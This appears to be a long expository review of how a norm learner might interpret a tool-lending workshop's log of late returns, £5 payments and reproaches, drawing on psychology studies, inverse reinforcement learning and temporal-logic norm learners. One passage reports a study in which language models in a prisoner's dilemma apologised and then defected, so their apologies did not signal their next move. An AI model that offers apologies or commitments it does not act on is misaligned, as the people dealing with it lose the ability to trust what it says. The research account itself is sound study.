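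| Mistaken exception | He thought an urgent job excused him | He has since found out that it didn't |
| Knowing breach | She knew the rule and could have followed it, but kept the drill | She recognises the breach, and may have planned to pay all along |

In each case the payment suggests that the borrower recognised the breach at some point, but not that they intended it. Even young children make amends for accidents. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello tested 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds in *The early emergence of guilt-motivated prosocial behavior*. They varied whether the child had caused a mishap and whether it harmed anyone. The three-year-olds did most to repair the damage when they had caused a mishap that harmed someone.

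The timing of a payment can help show whether a breach was a mistake. A borrower who pays in advance, at three in the afternoon, hasn't made a slip, because he already expects to break the rule. If he pays only after somebody reproaches him, he may not have known the rule, or may have thought he was exempt. The workshop's totals don't include payment times.

The error reading also covers faulty recording, and a payment is good evidence against that too. If the drill was on the rack all along and the log was wrong, the borrower had no reason to put £5 in the box. So the log is probably right about the nine evenings with a payment. The unpaid evening is the most likely recording mistake, although that borrower may instead have never learned the rule or not cared about it.

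Mistaken beliefs are harder to spot than slips. Waddington, Proft and colleagues (2023), in *Five-year-old children value reasons in apologies for belief-based accidents*, contrast tripping and breaking someone's cup with eating a sandwich that you wrongly think is yours. The person who trips looks surprised, but the person who eats the sandwich does so on purpose, so observers can't tell it was a mistake unless that person explains it.

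In one study, 96 four- and five-year-olds saw a story in which two girls each ripped a boy's picture and apologised, and one girl also gave a reason. When the girls had ripped the pictures deliberately, the reason was "I thought this was my picture", and five-year-olds preferred the girl who gave it. They showed no preference when both girls had visibly ripped the pictures by accident, and four-year-olds showed none in either situation. The five-year-olds' preference was modest, and a direct comparison of the two situations found a clear difference only when the experimenters asked which girl should look after the child's toy.

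A learner can therefore get information from an apology that a £5 note in a box doesn't provide. A review, *AI Apology* (2024), notes that offenders may reveal what they knew, believed and intended when they explain themselves, so the learner would benefit from a record of what borrowers said.

### Making amends and trying again

People also correct mistakes that break no rule. Suppose a borrower hangs the drill on the wrong hook an hour before closing time, notices, and moves it to the right one. She has undone a failed step in a task, and nothing remains to put right. A borrower who pays £5 the next morning hasn't undone anything, because the drill was missing all night.

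Robot learners already use corrections of the first kind. The method in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) learns from retries which parts of a demonstration were mistakes, and gives those parts less weight when the robot copies the demonstration. This makes sense for the wrong hook, because the second attempt is what the borrower should have done the first time. But a learner that treated the £5 payment as a second attempt at returning the drill would adopt the price reading, in which paying is another way to complete the task.

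### Allowing for mistakes

The simplest way to model error is to assume a fixed violation rate. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan count a norm as present in a community if people comply with it at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the allowed frequency of violations. If ε is 0.1, the duty to return tools still counts as a norm despite the ten late evenings. However, a learner that applied a 10% rate evenly to all evenings would predict that tools were kept on two of the 20 urgent evenings and eight of the 80 quiet ones, whereas the log shows eight urgent evenings and two quiet ones.

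A more flexible approach assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". The demonstrator chooses option a with probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the option's value and β measures how consistently they pick better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become more likely to choose the best option.

With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value. On quiet evenings borrowers returned the tool 78 times and kept it twice, so the odds are 39 to 1 and βΔ is about 3.7. On urgent evenings the odds are 12 to 8, so βΔ is about 0.4. The model can represent people failing more often when complying means giving up more.

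But the log determines only the product of β and Δ. The same log could come from members who often make mistakes but care a lot about returning tools, or from members who rarely make mistakes but care only a little. To tell which, the learner has to assume something about how often people make mistakes. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the example of assuming that people err between 0.1% and 5% of the time. If values run from 0 to 1, that puts β between about 3 and 7.

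The rate on quiet evenings, two kept tools in 80 evenings or 2.5%, fits that range, so both could easily be slips. The 40% rate on urgent evenings is far above it. The range is only an assumption, but it suggests that the learner shouldn't explain all ten late evenings the same way.

The noisily rational model also handles mistaken beliefs poorly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's judgements of AI outputs, points out that a fixed β treats every departure from what people value as uniform random noise rather than systematic bias. If a borrower wrongly believes that urgent jobs are exempt and repeatedly keeps the tool on urgent evenings, the model infers a weaker preference for returning it. The paper proposes varying β so that less reliable observations count for less.

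Ignorance raises a similar problem. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that perfectly Boltzmann-rational people would have to know exactly how good each option was. A new member who hasn't heard of the rule doesn't know that. The paper also considers "no-regret" learners, whose choices become, on average, about as good as the best fixed strategy. Someone watching them can in general learn only which action they prefer in each situation.

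The paper's guarantees on how accurately an observer can recover a Boltzmann-rational person's preferences depend on how often that person visits each situation. In the workshop, a tool is still out after closing time on only one evening in ten, so the learner knows least about the situation where the secondary obligation applies.

Breaches that people commit knowingly cause a different problem if they are frequent. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shopper who can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and getting caught costs $100. Stealing then pays better than buying if the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A program that infers values from such shoppers' behaviour will learn to shoplift. In the workshop, if borrowers had kept the tool on 12 urgent evenings and returned it on eight,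 a noisily rational model would assign a higher value to keeping it.

### Deleting the bad evenings

A learner can remove mistakes from its data instead of modelling them. This is common in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying demonstrations. *SynIL* (2026) describes older methods that need people to pick out the expert demonstrations beforehand, and two from 2026 that don't. One, by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, predicts progress on the task and removes poor samples automatically. The other, by Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, selects the smoothest movements.

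Filtering is harder when good demonstrations are in the minority. In the experiments in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), at least half the demonstrations were suboptimal. This made predictions less reliable for RIL, a method that assumes most demonstrations are optimal. The workshop should be easier, since borrowers returned the tool on 90 evenings out of 100. A filter could find and delete the ten evenings when it was late.

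But filtering out the late evenings would also discard all nine payments, as the robot that read the breaches as errors did. Secondary obligations are visible only in traces that contain a breach, so no evidence would remain that late borrowers must pay. The remaining 90 evenings are equally compatible with a rule that late borrowers must sweep the floor, or with no rule about them at all. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because the filter would delete the new late evenings too. The filter also assumes that every breach is an error, when the learner was supposed to find out whether it was.

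Giving the late evenings less weight is only slightly better. If each late evening counted for a tenth as much, the learner that reached odds of about five to one in favour of the payment rule would instead end up at about five and a half to one against it.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) also criticizes low weights for leaving useful information in noisy demonstrations unused. Its method identifies the noisy demonstrations and then restores them. But if restoring an evening when the drill came back late means changing it to one when the drill came back on time, the payment is lost again.

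Judging parts of a trace separately would be better. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) aims to extract what is useful from imperfect demonstrations, and compares finding their bad segments to detecting outliers. But a payment made on nine evenings in 100 is also an outlier. Progress on the task is no better a guide, because putting £5 in a box doesn't help anyone finish a job.

A norm learner could instead split each late trace at closing time. It could discount the part before closing when learning what borrowers should do with a tool during the day, and give full weight to the part after closing when learning what they should do once a tool is late. The payments would then still count as evidence even if every late return had been a mistake.

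### What observers conclude from amends

People who see remorse after a harmful act tend to think the act was less deliberate. In *The effects of post-transgression remorse on perceived aggression*, Tedeschi, Schwartz and colleagues (1978) described two boys tripping a little girl with a rope. When one boy expressed remorse, participants thought he had meant less harm and was less likely to do it again than when he expressed pleasure, and they punished him less. Some of this difference may be because the pleasure made him look worse.

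Children draw similar conclusions. Darby and Schlenker (1989), in *Children's reactions to transgressions*, found that second and fifth graders were more likely to think a child had damaged someone's property by accident if the child later seemed remorseful. But when the child had a bad reputation, they attributed more of the remorse to worry about punishment. A norm learner could likewise be more suspicious of a borrower who is late every week, even if they pay each time.

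Reparation seems to change how people see the original act much less than how they see the response to it. *Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with a total of 297 US adults, who read about prominent people saying or doing something prejudiced. Some of these people then apologised, offered reparation, or did both. In the first study, reparation improved ratings of the response by an effect size of 0.97, where 0.2 counts as small. It reduced the perceived harm by only 0.11 in that study and 0.17 in the next. An apology reduced perceived harm overall in just one of the three studies. The measure of harm combined severity with intent, so even these small effects may not reflect a change in perceived intent.

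Amends might also show that someone accepts the rule. *Young children's responses to guilt displays* (Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2011) describes guilt as a sign that offenders know the group's norms and want to conform. In the study, five-year-olds preferred an offender who looked guilty and gave that person more resources, while four-year-olds responded only to an explicit apology. However, the children judged how nice the offenders were and how the victim would feel, not whether the offenders accepted a rule.

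None of these experiments tested whether amends lead an observer to infer that a rule exists. *The Social Power of Regret* (van der Schalk, Kuppens and colleagues, 2014) provides the closest evidence. In one study, some of the 341 participants received only 15 of another player's 50 tokens, then watched a video of that player expressing pride or regret. When they later divided 50 tokens with someone new, their odds of offering at least half were about three times as high if the first player had expressed regret. Earlier experiments with a more extreme 45–5 split found no such effect.

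In those earlier experiments, people also became less fair after seeing someone regret a fair split. Seeing someone regret an act seems to discourage it, whether or not the act broke a rule. A borrower who regrets keeping a drill may have a personal reason, so a learner can't infer from the regret alone that keeping it broke a rule.

Onlookers' reactions are more informative about whether a rule exists. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports an experiment in which 200 US adults judged scenes about littering and leaving a tray on a restaurant table. Seeing someone leave a tray made them less confident that a norm against it existed, and seeing another person ask for the tray to be returned made them more confident again. *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* reports similar results from an experiment in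 which one member of a group did a task differently from the others. If the others looked angry, participants concluded that a newcomer should do the task the group's way, but they were less sure if the others looked sad. The workshop's six reproaches are therefore probably better evidence that a rule exists than its nine payments are.

If some of the borrowers are AI agents, an apology may not even show that there was a breach. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, put pairs of language models in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told the models what had happened in the previous round, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral Large 3 almost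 always apologised even when it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. In all 30 such trials where the models knew only the latest outcome, both players apologised and then defected.

Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes apologised after both players had cooperated. But when it alone had defected, its apologies were somewhat predictive of its next move. It cooperated in the next round 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. A learner watching agents like these would have to find out what each agent's apologies mean before using them as evidence about the rules.

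## Can behaviour alone show which reading is right?

Behaviour can quickly rule out some readings of the workshop log, but it leaves others as likely as they were before. A learner can find out which by using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on evidence. To compare two readings, it works out how probable the log would be if each were true, then divides one probability by the other to get the likelihood ratio. It multiplies its starting odds by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 20 turns even odds into odds of 20 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves any odds unchanged.

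### What the nine payments rule out

Take a version of the error reading in which payments have nothing to do with late tools. People put £5 in the box for some other reason, such as a donation, on 2% of evenings, whether or not a tool is out. Under the secondary-obligation reading, suppose people who keep a tool pay 90% of the time. The probabilities of nine payments and one non-payment on the ten late evenings are then:

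- Error: 0.02⁹ × 0.98, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.
- Secondary obligation: 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039.

The ratio is about 8 × 10¹³, or 80 trillion to one in favour of the secondary obligation.

Choosing a 90% payment rate after seeing nine payments in ten is slightly unfair. A learner that began by treating every payment rate as equally likely would get a ratio about a quarter as large, which is still enormous. Even if people put £5 in the box on 30% of evenings, the evidence would favour the 90% rate by about 2,800 to one.

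But this only rules out the claim that the payments are unrelated to the late tools. Forgetful borrowers who paid once they noticed their mistake could have made the same nine payments.

### Why payments can't tell amends from a fee

Now compare the secondary-obligation reading with the price reading. Let k be the probability that a borrower keeps the tool and q the probability that someone who keeps it pays. Neither reading specifies k, so the learner has to estimate it from the log. Under both readings, the probability of the log is:

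- k¹⁰ × (1 − k)⁹⁰ × q⁹ × (1 − q)

Both readings give the same formula for the probability of the log, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the learner thought the payments were three times as likely to be amends as a fee before it saw the log, it should still think so afterwards. It can learn from the payments that keeping a tool leads to paying, but not whether keeping it is wrong.

A learner could get a different answer by assuming that people keep tools more often when they are only renting them. If it expects borrowers to keep the tool on 30% of evenings under a price and 10% under a duty, the log is about 110,000 times more likely under the duty reading. But if it expects people to want a drill overnight on only 10% of evenings, the log is equally likely under both readings. The result depends entirely on the assumption about demand, which could easily be wrong, since most of the Haifa day-care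 parents came on time even when lateness had a price.

Observing more evenings wouldn't help either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general result about two worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. For example, two workshops could have identical logs even though the £5 is amends in one and a fee in the other. If having the drill for an evening is worth £8 to the robot, it should return the drill in the first workshop but would do better to keep it in the second. A program whose only input is the log must behave the same way in both. If it returns the drill 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time in the first workshop and 30% in the second. The two success rates can't add up to more than 100%, so the program is wrong at least half the time in at least one workshop, however long the log is.

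The same problem affects attempts to infer what people value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns in a standard model of choice, which include how much people discount the future, what they value and how they think one situation leads to another. With |S| situations and |A| actions, the model has 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, but the observed choices provide only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. For two kinds of evening, urgent and quiet, and two actions, returning and keeping, there are 11 unknowns and two observed rates. The learner has to add assumptions or find a different kind of evidence.

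### Choosing the simplest explanation

When two explanations fit the evidence equally well, people often choose the simpler one. A learner could do the same with the workshop's rules, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that simplicity can be a poor guide to what people want.

We can model a person's behaviour as the product of what they value and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the actions. Any set of values fits any behaviour if the learner can choose a suitable planner, because the planner might produce the same actions whatever the values are.

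A preference for short descriptions doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that are about as short as any explanation could be. Applied to the workshop, they are:

- The borrowers value nothing and act purely from habit.
- On every evening, the borrowers wanted to do exactly what they did.
- On every evening, the borrowers wanted the opposite, and always chose what they wanted least.

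A sensible explanation, in which most people care about returning tools but sometimes forget, would need a longer description. An explanation with all the values reversed would be about as long as the sensible one. These results are partly informal, because the length of a description depends on its language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

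Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's values or reasoning that observation alone can't provide. They connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. For the workshop, a useful normative assumption is that people tend to reproach others for things they consider wrong.

### What the reproaches add

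Suppose onlookers reproach someone who keeps a tool 50% of the time if keeping it breaks a rule, and 5% of the time if the borrower is only renting it. The log has six reproaches in ten late evenings:

- Secondary obligation: 0.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.00098.
- Price: 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.000000013.

The ratio is about 77,000 in favour of the secondary obligation. Six reproaches have separated two readings that no number of payments could separate.

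This number is more sensitive to the assumptions than the 80 trillion. If people sometimes grumble at anyone who rents the last drill, so that the rate of reproach under a price is 20%, the ratio falls to about 37. The calculation also treats the six reproaches as independent. If one irritable member made all of them, they provide little more evidence than a single reproach, which favours the secondary obligation by only ten to one.

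The irritable member might also want the drill for himself. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) tested how much an observer's view of the punisher matters. They gave 358 people stories about made-up societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and punishes them harshly, mildly or not at all. When participants knew that the authority cared about justice, they rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. When they knew that the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference was about 0.7 points.

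But participants who had learned beforehand that the act was harmless barely changed their minds about it, and instead thought that the authority was biased against the person it punished. Radkani and colleagues explain these results with a model in which observers update their beliefs about the act and the punisher together. In the workshop, two learners could therefore reason correctly from their starting beliefs and still disagree. One that was already confident the £5 was a fee could dismiss all six reproaches as spite, while another that trusted the members would conclude that keeping tools is wrong.

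How much people blame someone can also help a learner recognise mistakes. Researchers have found that people put more blame for a bad outcome on someone who acted knowingly and intentionally. *Inference from social evaluation*, by Davis, Allen and colleagues, shows that people can also reason from the blame back to what happened. In one of its examples, a student blames George more than Amanda for their group's failing grade, and the listener infers that George didn't try very hard. In the workshop, the onlookers might have seen that the borrower had just forgotten on the four late evenings without a reproach.

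*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives reproaches a larger role. It defines a normative action as one backed by a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning, so the reproaches are part of what makes returning tools a norm. The theory counts gossip, praise and smiles as sanctions, along with criticism and formal punishment, and treats sanctions partly as messages to bystanders about what is acceptable.

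Gossip and a missing smile are much harder to record than a shouted complaint. *SCENE* (2026) tests whether language models can spot such signals by putting the models into group chats where the other participants follow a hidden norm. It scores recognising a sanction separately from inferring the norm and from adapting to it. If a learner in the workshop noticed only half the reproaches, it would record reproaches for about three in ten late evenings instead of six in ten, and would underestimate how strongly people objected unless it allowed for the ones it had missed.

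### Temptation or justification?

Borrowers kept the tool on 8 of the 20 urgent evenings and only 2 of the 80 others. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern is about 16,000 times as probable if the rate is 40% on urgent evenings and 2.5% on others as it is if the rate is 10% on all evenings.

Both readings predict this pattern, because an urgent job may justify keeping the drill and also makes keeping it more tempting. People keep the drill more often on urgent evenings either because an exception allows it or because they have more to gain by breaking the rule. Neither reading specifies how much more often, so the pattern is again equally likely under both. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the pattern doesn't favour the exception reading.

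The payments don't help much, because someone who was justified in keeping the drill may still owe compensation. The reproaches help more. Suppose, as before, that onlookers reproach people 50% of the time for breaking the rule and 5% of the time otherwise. If there is an exception, few reproaches should fall on the eight late evenings with an urgent job. The totals don't show which evenings the six reproaches fell on, but the learner can add up the probabilities of all the ways they could have been distributed. Six reproaches are about 2,100 times as probable without an exception as with one.

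That calculation assumes onlookers know when someone has an urgent job. Somebody who sees only an empty hook might reproach a borrower who was entitled to keep the drill. If onlookers know about the job half the time, the rate of reproach on those evenings under the exception reading rises from 5% to 27.5%, and the ratio drops from 2,100 to about 4.5.

The learner could do better by looking for evenings that are tempting but provide no excuse, such as when a borrower is halfway through building a birdhouse for fun and wants to carry on. If people keep the drill about as often on such evenings as on urgent ones, the urgent jobs are probably just a temptation. The reverse case, an excuse with little temptation, is less useful. A borrower whose urgent job no longer requires the drill would probably return it even if she were allowed to keep it.

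It would also help to know who keeps the drill. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* models norms as shared by everyone in a situation and desires as varying from person to person, and finds that people distinguish the two in their own judgements. If there is an exception for urgent jobs, it applies to the workshop's most scrupulous members too. If they keep the drill on urgent evenings and never on quiet ones, the exception reading becomes more likely. But if they return it even when a job is urgent, that could just mean they needed it less.

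### How far does a rule reach?

An exception limits which cases a rule covers. Psychologists have studied the related question of how people decide whom a rule covers when they see only a few violations.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults an imaginary island with two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the label "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether other islanders were breaking the rule too. The experiment varied the share of islanders who belonged to the group in the video.

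The idea behind this is the "size principle". If a rule bans ribbons for everybody, it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to come from a small minority. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the likelihood of n violations as (1/size)ⁿ, where "size" is the share of ribbon-wearers that the rule covers. If the group makes up 20% of the island, four violations favour the narrow rule by (1/0.2)⁴, or 625 to one.

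| Size of the group in the video | Odds favouring a rule for that group only | How often participants applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |
| 100% | Even | 71% |

Participants responded to the group's size in the right direction, but less strongly than the formula suggests. At odds of 625 to one, someone with no prior preference between the two rules should almost never apply the rule to the other group, but participants did so 28% of the time. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out expecting rules to be broad.

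The 2023 article adds an experiment with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone whatever its size. The general preference for broad rules resembles van der Torre and Tan's advice to assume a violation unless there is evidence of an exception.

Even when violations were labelled, they didn't show which rule had been broken. Partington and colleagues point out that four Hibbles in forbidden hats are compatible with a rule against hats, against Hibbles, or against Hibbles in hats. The workshop's learner has a harder task because nobody labels the violations, and the closest it gets to a label is a reproach.

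In the islanders model, a single labelled violation outside the group would eliminate the narrow rule. At least four of the workshop's six reproaches came on urgent evenings, so a learner that treated each reproach as a reliable label would reject the exception outright. That would be hasty if the onlookers didn't know about the jobs.

The size principle also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the violations. If the only member who complains visits on Tuesdays, the learner could infer that the rule applies only on Tuesdays.

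### Changing the payment

Passive observation can't separate two readings that predict the same log, but a change in the workshop might make their predictions differ.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. An expert always takes a route worth 9 points, although a shorter route is worth 10. One program infers that the shorter route passes through a forbidden spot. Another infers that the spot carries a penalty of, say, 1.5 points, which reduces the value of the shorter route to 8.5. Both programs copy the expert perfectly. But if the value of the longer route fell to 8, the program that inferred a penalty would switch to the shorter route, while the one that inferred a ban would not.

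Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that penalties are easier to learn than constraints. Their limit on how much data a program needs is 1/(1 − γ)² times as high for constraints as for penalties, where γ measures how much weight the program gives to future rewards. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 100 times as high. But a penalty may fail to keep a program safe in a new environment, where different rewards can outweigh it.

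The same test applies to the secondary-obligation reading, even though it isn't a strict ban, since borrowers do sometimes keep the tool. Suppose the members cut the payment from £5 to 50p. If the payment was a fee, we would expect people to keep the drill on every evening when having it is worth more than 50p. If the payment was amends, we would expect those who return tools because they ought to to mostly go on returning them. Raising the payment is less informative, because a larger sum discourages people under both readings.

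The members could replace the £5 with a harmless token, such as a red card to hang on the empty hook. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless punishments that communicate disapproval to work as well as harmful ones. The card should therefore discourage borrowers who care about the message, but not someone who saw the £5 as rent, because the drill would now be free.

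Changing a payment can also change what people think about the act. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023) reviews a study of music file-sharing from the early 2000s. When young adults learned of harsher penalties, those who had never shared files thought it more unethical, while those who had shared files thought it less unethical. A cut to 50p might persuade some borrowers that keeping tools late had never mattered much. The learner would then see more late tools and might conclude that the £5 had been a fee, as it might with the Haifa parents. It should record how borrowers respond in the first few days separately from how they behave months later, although even the first response may reflect both the lower payment and a changed view of lateness.

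### Hiding, hurrying and staying angry

Other behaviour can separate the readings without anyone having to change the rules:

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower hides the drill or sneaks out with it | Keeping it is wrong, since people rarely hide something they are renting | She may be hiding it from thieves, or avoiding a £5 fee |
| The borrower goes to great trouble to return the drill on time | Returning it matters more to her than saving £5 | She may fear something worse than the payment, such as losing her membership |
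| Other members stay angry after she has paid | The £5 didn't simply buy permission | They may be angry because she paid late or brought the drill back dirty |

The second kind of evidence is especially useful because the learner can compare it with the size of the payment. Someone who thinks of the £5 as a fee might walk ten minutes to avoid it, but wouldn't take an £8 taxi. If borrowers regularly spend more than £5 to return a drill by closing time, the price reading doesn't easily explain why. Fear of expulsion could explain it, but then the £5 isn't the only consequence of keeping a drill late.

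Anger after payment is more informative than its absence. If the members calm down as soon as the £5 is in the box, they may have accepted it either as amends or as a fee.

Concealment is weak evidence about slips, because people can't plan to hide something they don't know they are doing. A borrower who discovers the drill in her bag might still sneak it back in the morning out of embarrassment. Knowing when she began hiding it would help the learner tell her apart from someone who had planned to keep it.

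### Asking people

The borrowers' explanations could distinguish all four readings. "I forgot" suggests an error, "I had to finish the roof before it rained" suggests an exception, "it was worth a fiver" suggests a price, and "I know I shouldn't have" suggests a secondary obligation. But people who have broken a rule have a motive to claim that they forgot or had a good excuse. And someone who says it was worth a fiver may be describing her own calculation rather than the rule.

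Asking the members directly avoids some of these problems, if the question is the right one. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) analyses when people's statements can fill the gaps left by their choices. The statements have to distinguish the different types of people. If they do so only partly, for example because people with different views give the same answer, much of the uncertainty remains, even if researchers can match each person's statements to their choices.

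"Do borrowers have to return tools by closing time?" is therefore a bad question. The members will say yes whether the £5 is amends or a late fee. These questions would be better:

- If someone keeps the drill and pays the £5, was it wrong to keep it?
- Would it have been wrong if she had an urgent job?
- Would you mind if everybody kept tools whenever they liked, as long as they paid?

The first question separates a price from a secondary obligation because it asks only about keeping the drill, not about the whole episode. The second tests for an exception. The third checks the answer to the first, since people may call something wrong out of politeness or habit. The third can also mislead, because members could object to empty hooks for purely practical reasons even if each borrower had been entitled to keep a tool.

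The members may also disagree. If seven say that keeping the drill is wrong and three say it's fine as long as the borrower pays, the learner shouldn't treat the three answers as noise, because the few people who see the £5 as a fee may account for most of the late evenings.

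## What do existing norm learners do with a repaired breach?

Several published norm learners still work when people sometimes break the rules. They weren't designed to handle amends, but most would still infer something from the nine evenings when a borrower kept a tool and paid. Nobody has run them on the workshop log, so the results below come from working through their published steps by hand, with simplifying assumptions where a method needs information that the log doesn't contain.

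### Counting for and against

Oren and Meneguzzi's second learner, which tolerates violations, keeps a prohibition if the ratio of evidence for it to evidence against it exceeds a threshold. It counts a step the person took as evidence against prohibiting that step. Evidence for a prohibition comes from steps that the person avoided but that appear in another plan for the same goal.

Suppose a borrower can end the evening by returning the tool, keeping it, or keeping it and paying, and that each evening counts once:

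| Step | Evenings avoided | Evenings taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the tool | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Paying £5 | 91 | 9 | 10.1 |

To the robot, paying looks more forbidden than keeping the drill. With a threshold of 5, it learns that it must neither keep the drill nor pay. If its battery dies across the room from the rack, it will treat putting £5 in the box as making things worse. With a threshold of 10, it learns that only the payment is forbidden.

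A longer log wouldn't fix this. If people pay only after keeping a tool, payments can't outnumber kept tools, so this way of counting will always make the repair look at least as forbidden as the breach.

Oren and Meneguzzi's printed algorithm differs from this in two ways. First, it adds one for every alternative plan that contains the step, not one for every evening. Two of the three plans involve keeping the tool, so the count for keeping becomes 180 to 10, a ratio of 18, while the count for paying stays at 91 to 9. Keeping the tool now looks worse than paying only because the list of plans includes more ways to keep it. Adding a fourth plan, in which the borrower keeps the tool and sweeps the floor, would raise the ratio for keeping to 27.

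Second, the printed steps never add to the count against an obligation. This is probably an oversight, since the accompanying text describes such a count. As a result, a single late evening makes keeping the tool look obligatory. A final check deletes any obligation and prohibition that contradict each other, so it removes both the ban on keeping the tool and the supposed duty to keep it. It also removes both the ban on paying and the duty to pay. Only the duty to return the tool remains, which is correct, but the robot has no rule for what to do when it is late.

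Oren and Meneguzzi's norms can't express contrary-to-duty obligations because each norm's context is a task, such as travelling to Paris, rather than a breach. A programmer could get around this by listing payment as a step in the task of keeping a tool. If the program also counted the evidence against obligations, a duty to pay while keeping a tool would score 9 to 1. But the programmer would already have to know that paying and keeping the tool are connected.

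### "If you keep it, pay"

Other learners write rules in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which describes sequences of events. In LTL, G means "always" and F means "eventually". Two formulas matter for the workshop:

| Rule | Formula | Evenings that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Never keep a tool | G(¬keep) | 10 |
| If you keep a tool, eventually pay | G(keep → F pay) | 1 |

A program might test a list of formulas like these and return every one that fails on no more than 5% of traces. It would reject the first rule, which fails on 10%, and return the second, which fails on 1%. A robot that follows only the second rule may keep the drill whenever it likes, as long as it pays. The program would have learned the price reading because it treated breaches of the primary obligation as too common to be noise.

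Published learners with an error tolerance are similar but not identical. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) looks for a short formula that misclassifies no more than a chosen share of the traces, set at 5% and 10% in its experiments. According to the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), the method turns the search into a problem with mandatory and optional conditions, and a solver satisfies as many of the optional ones as it can. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) describe the same problem.

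The difference is that these learners need somebody to label each trace as good or bad beforehand. The result for the workshop depends on the labels. If the log records only keeping and paying, a learner with a 5% tolerance that wants the shortest formula would return:

| Evenings labelled bad | Shortest acceptable rule |
|---|---|
| None | Anything goes |
| All 10 when the tool was kept | "Never keep" or "never pay" |
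| Only the unpaid one | Anything goes |

In the first and third rows, the learner can output a formula that is true on every evening, because it makes few enough mistakes and no formula is shorter. In the second row, it can output "never pay", which is as short as "never keep" and misclassifies only the unpaid evening. If the tolerance is zero and only the unpaid evening is labelled bad, the learner needs a rule that is broken on that evening alone, and it outputs "return the tool or pay". No labelling produces both a duty to return the tool and a duty to pay for keeping it.

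In plain LTL, the payment rule would add nothing to the ban on keeping a tool anyway. G(¬keep) implies G(keep → F pay), because someone who never keeps a tool never fails to pay for keeping one. Standard deontic logic makes the payment rule redundant in the same way. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) deals with this by extending LTL with a ⊗ operator for compensatory obligations, but the learners above don't search for formulas that use it.

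### Comparing people with chance

A learner can avoid the price reading by comparing how well people follow a rule with how well they would follow it by acting at random. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) introduced a program that does this, and *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) explains its two scores. One is the length of the formula. The other is the "violation cost" of the observed behaviour minus that of random behaviour, so a lower score is better. The violation cost is roughly the number of time steps someone would have to delete from a trace for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less.

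In the workshop, suppose that each broken rule counts as one deleted step, that later steps have the same weight as earlier ones, and that the program estimates from the log how often people keep tools. A random borrower keeps the tool half the time and pays on half of those evenings.

| Rule | Cost in the log | Cost at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never keep | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| If you keep, pay | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 |

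"Never keep" scores better, although people break it ten times as often, because it is harder to obey by accident. It is also shorter. The program therefore learns the primary obligation and doesn't conclude that paying makes it permissible to keep the tool.

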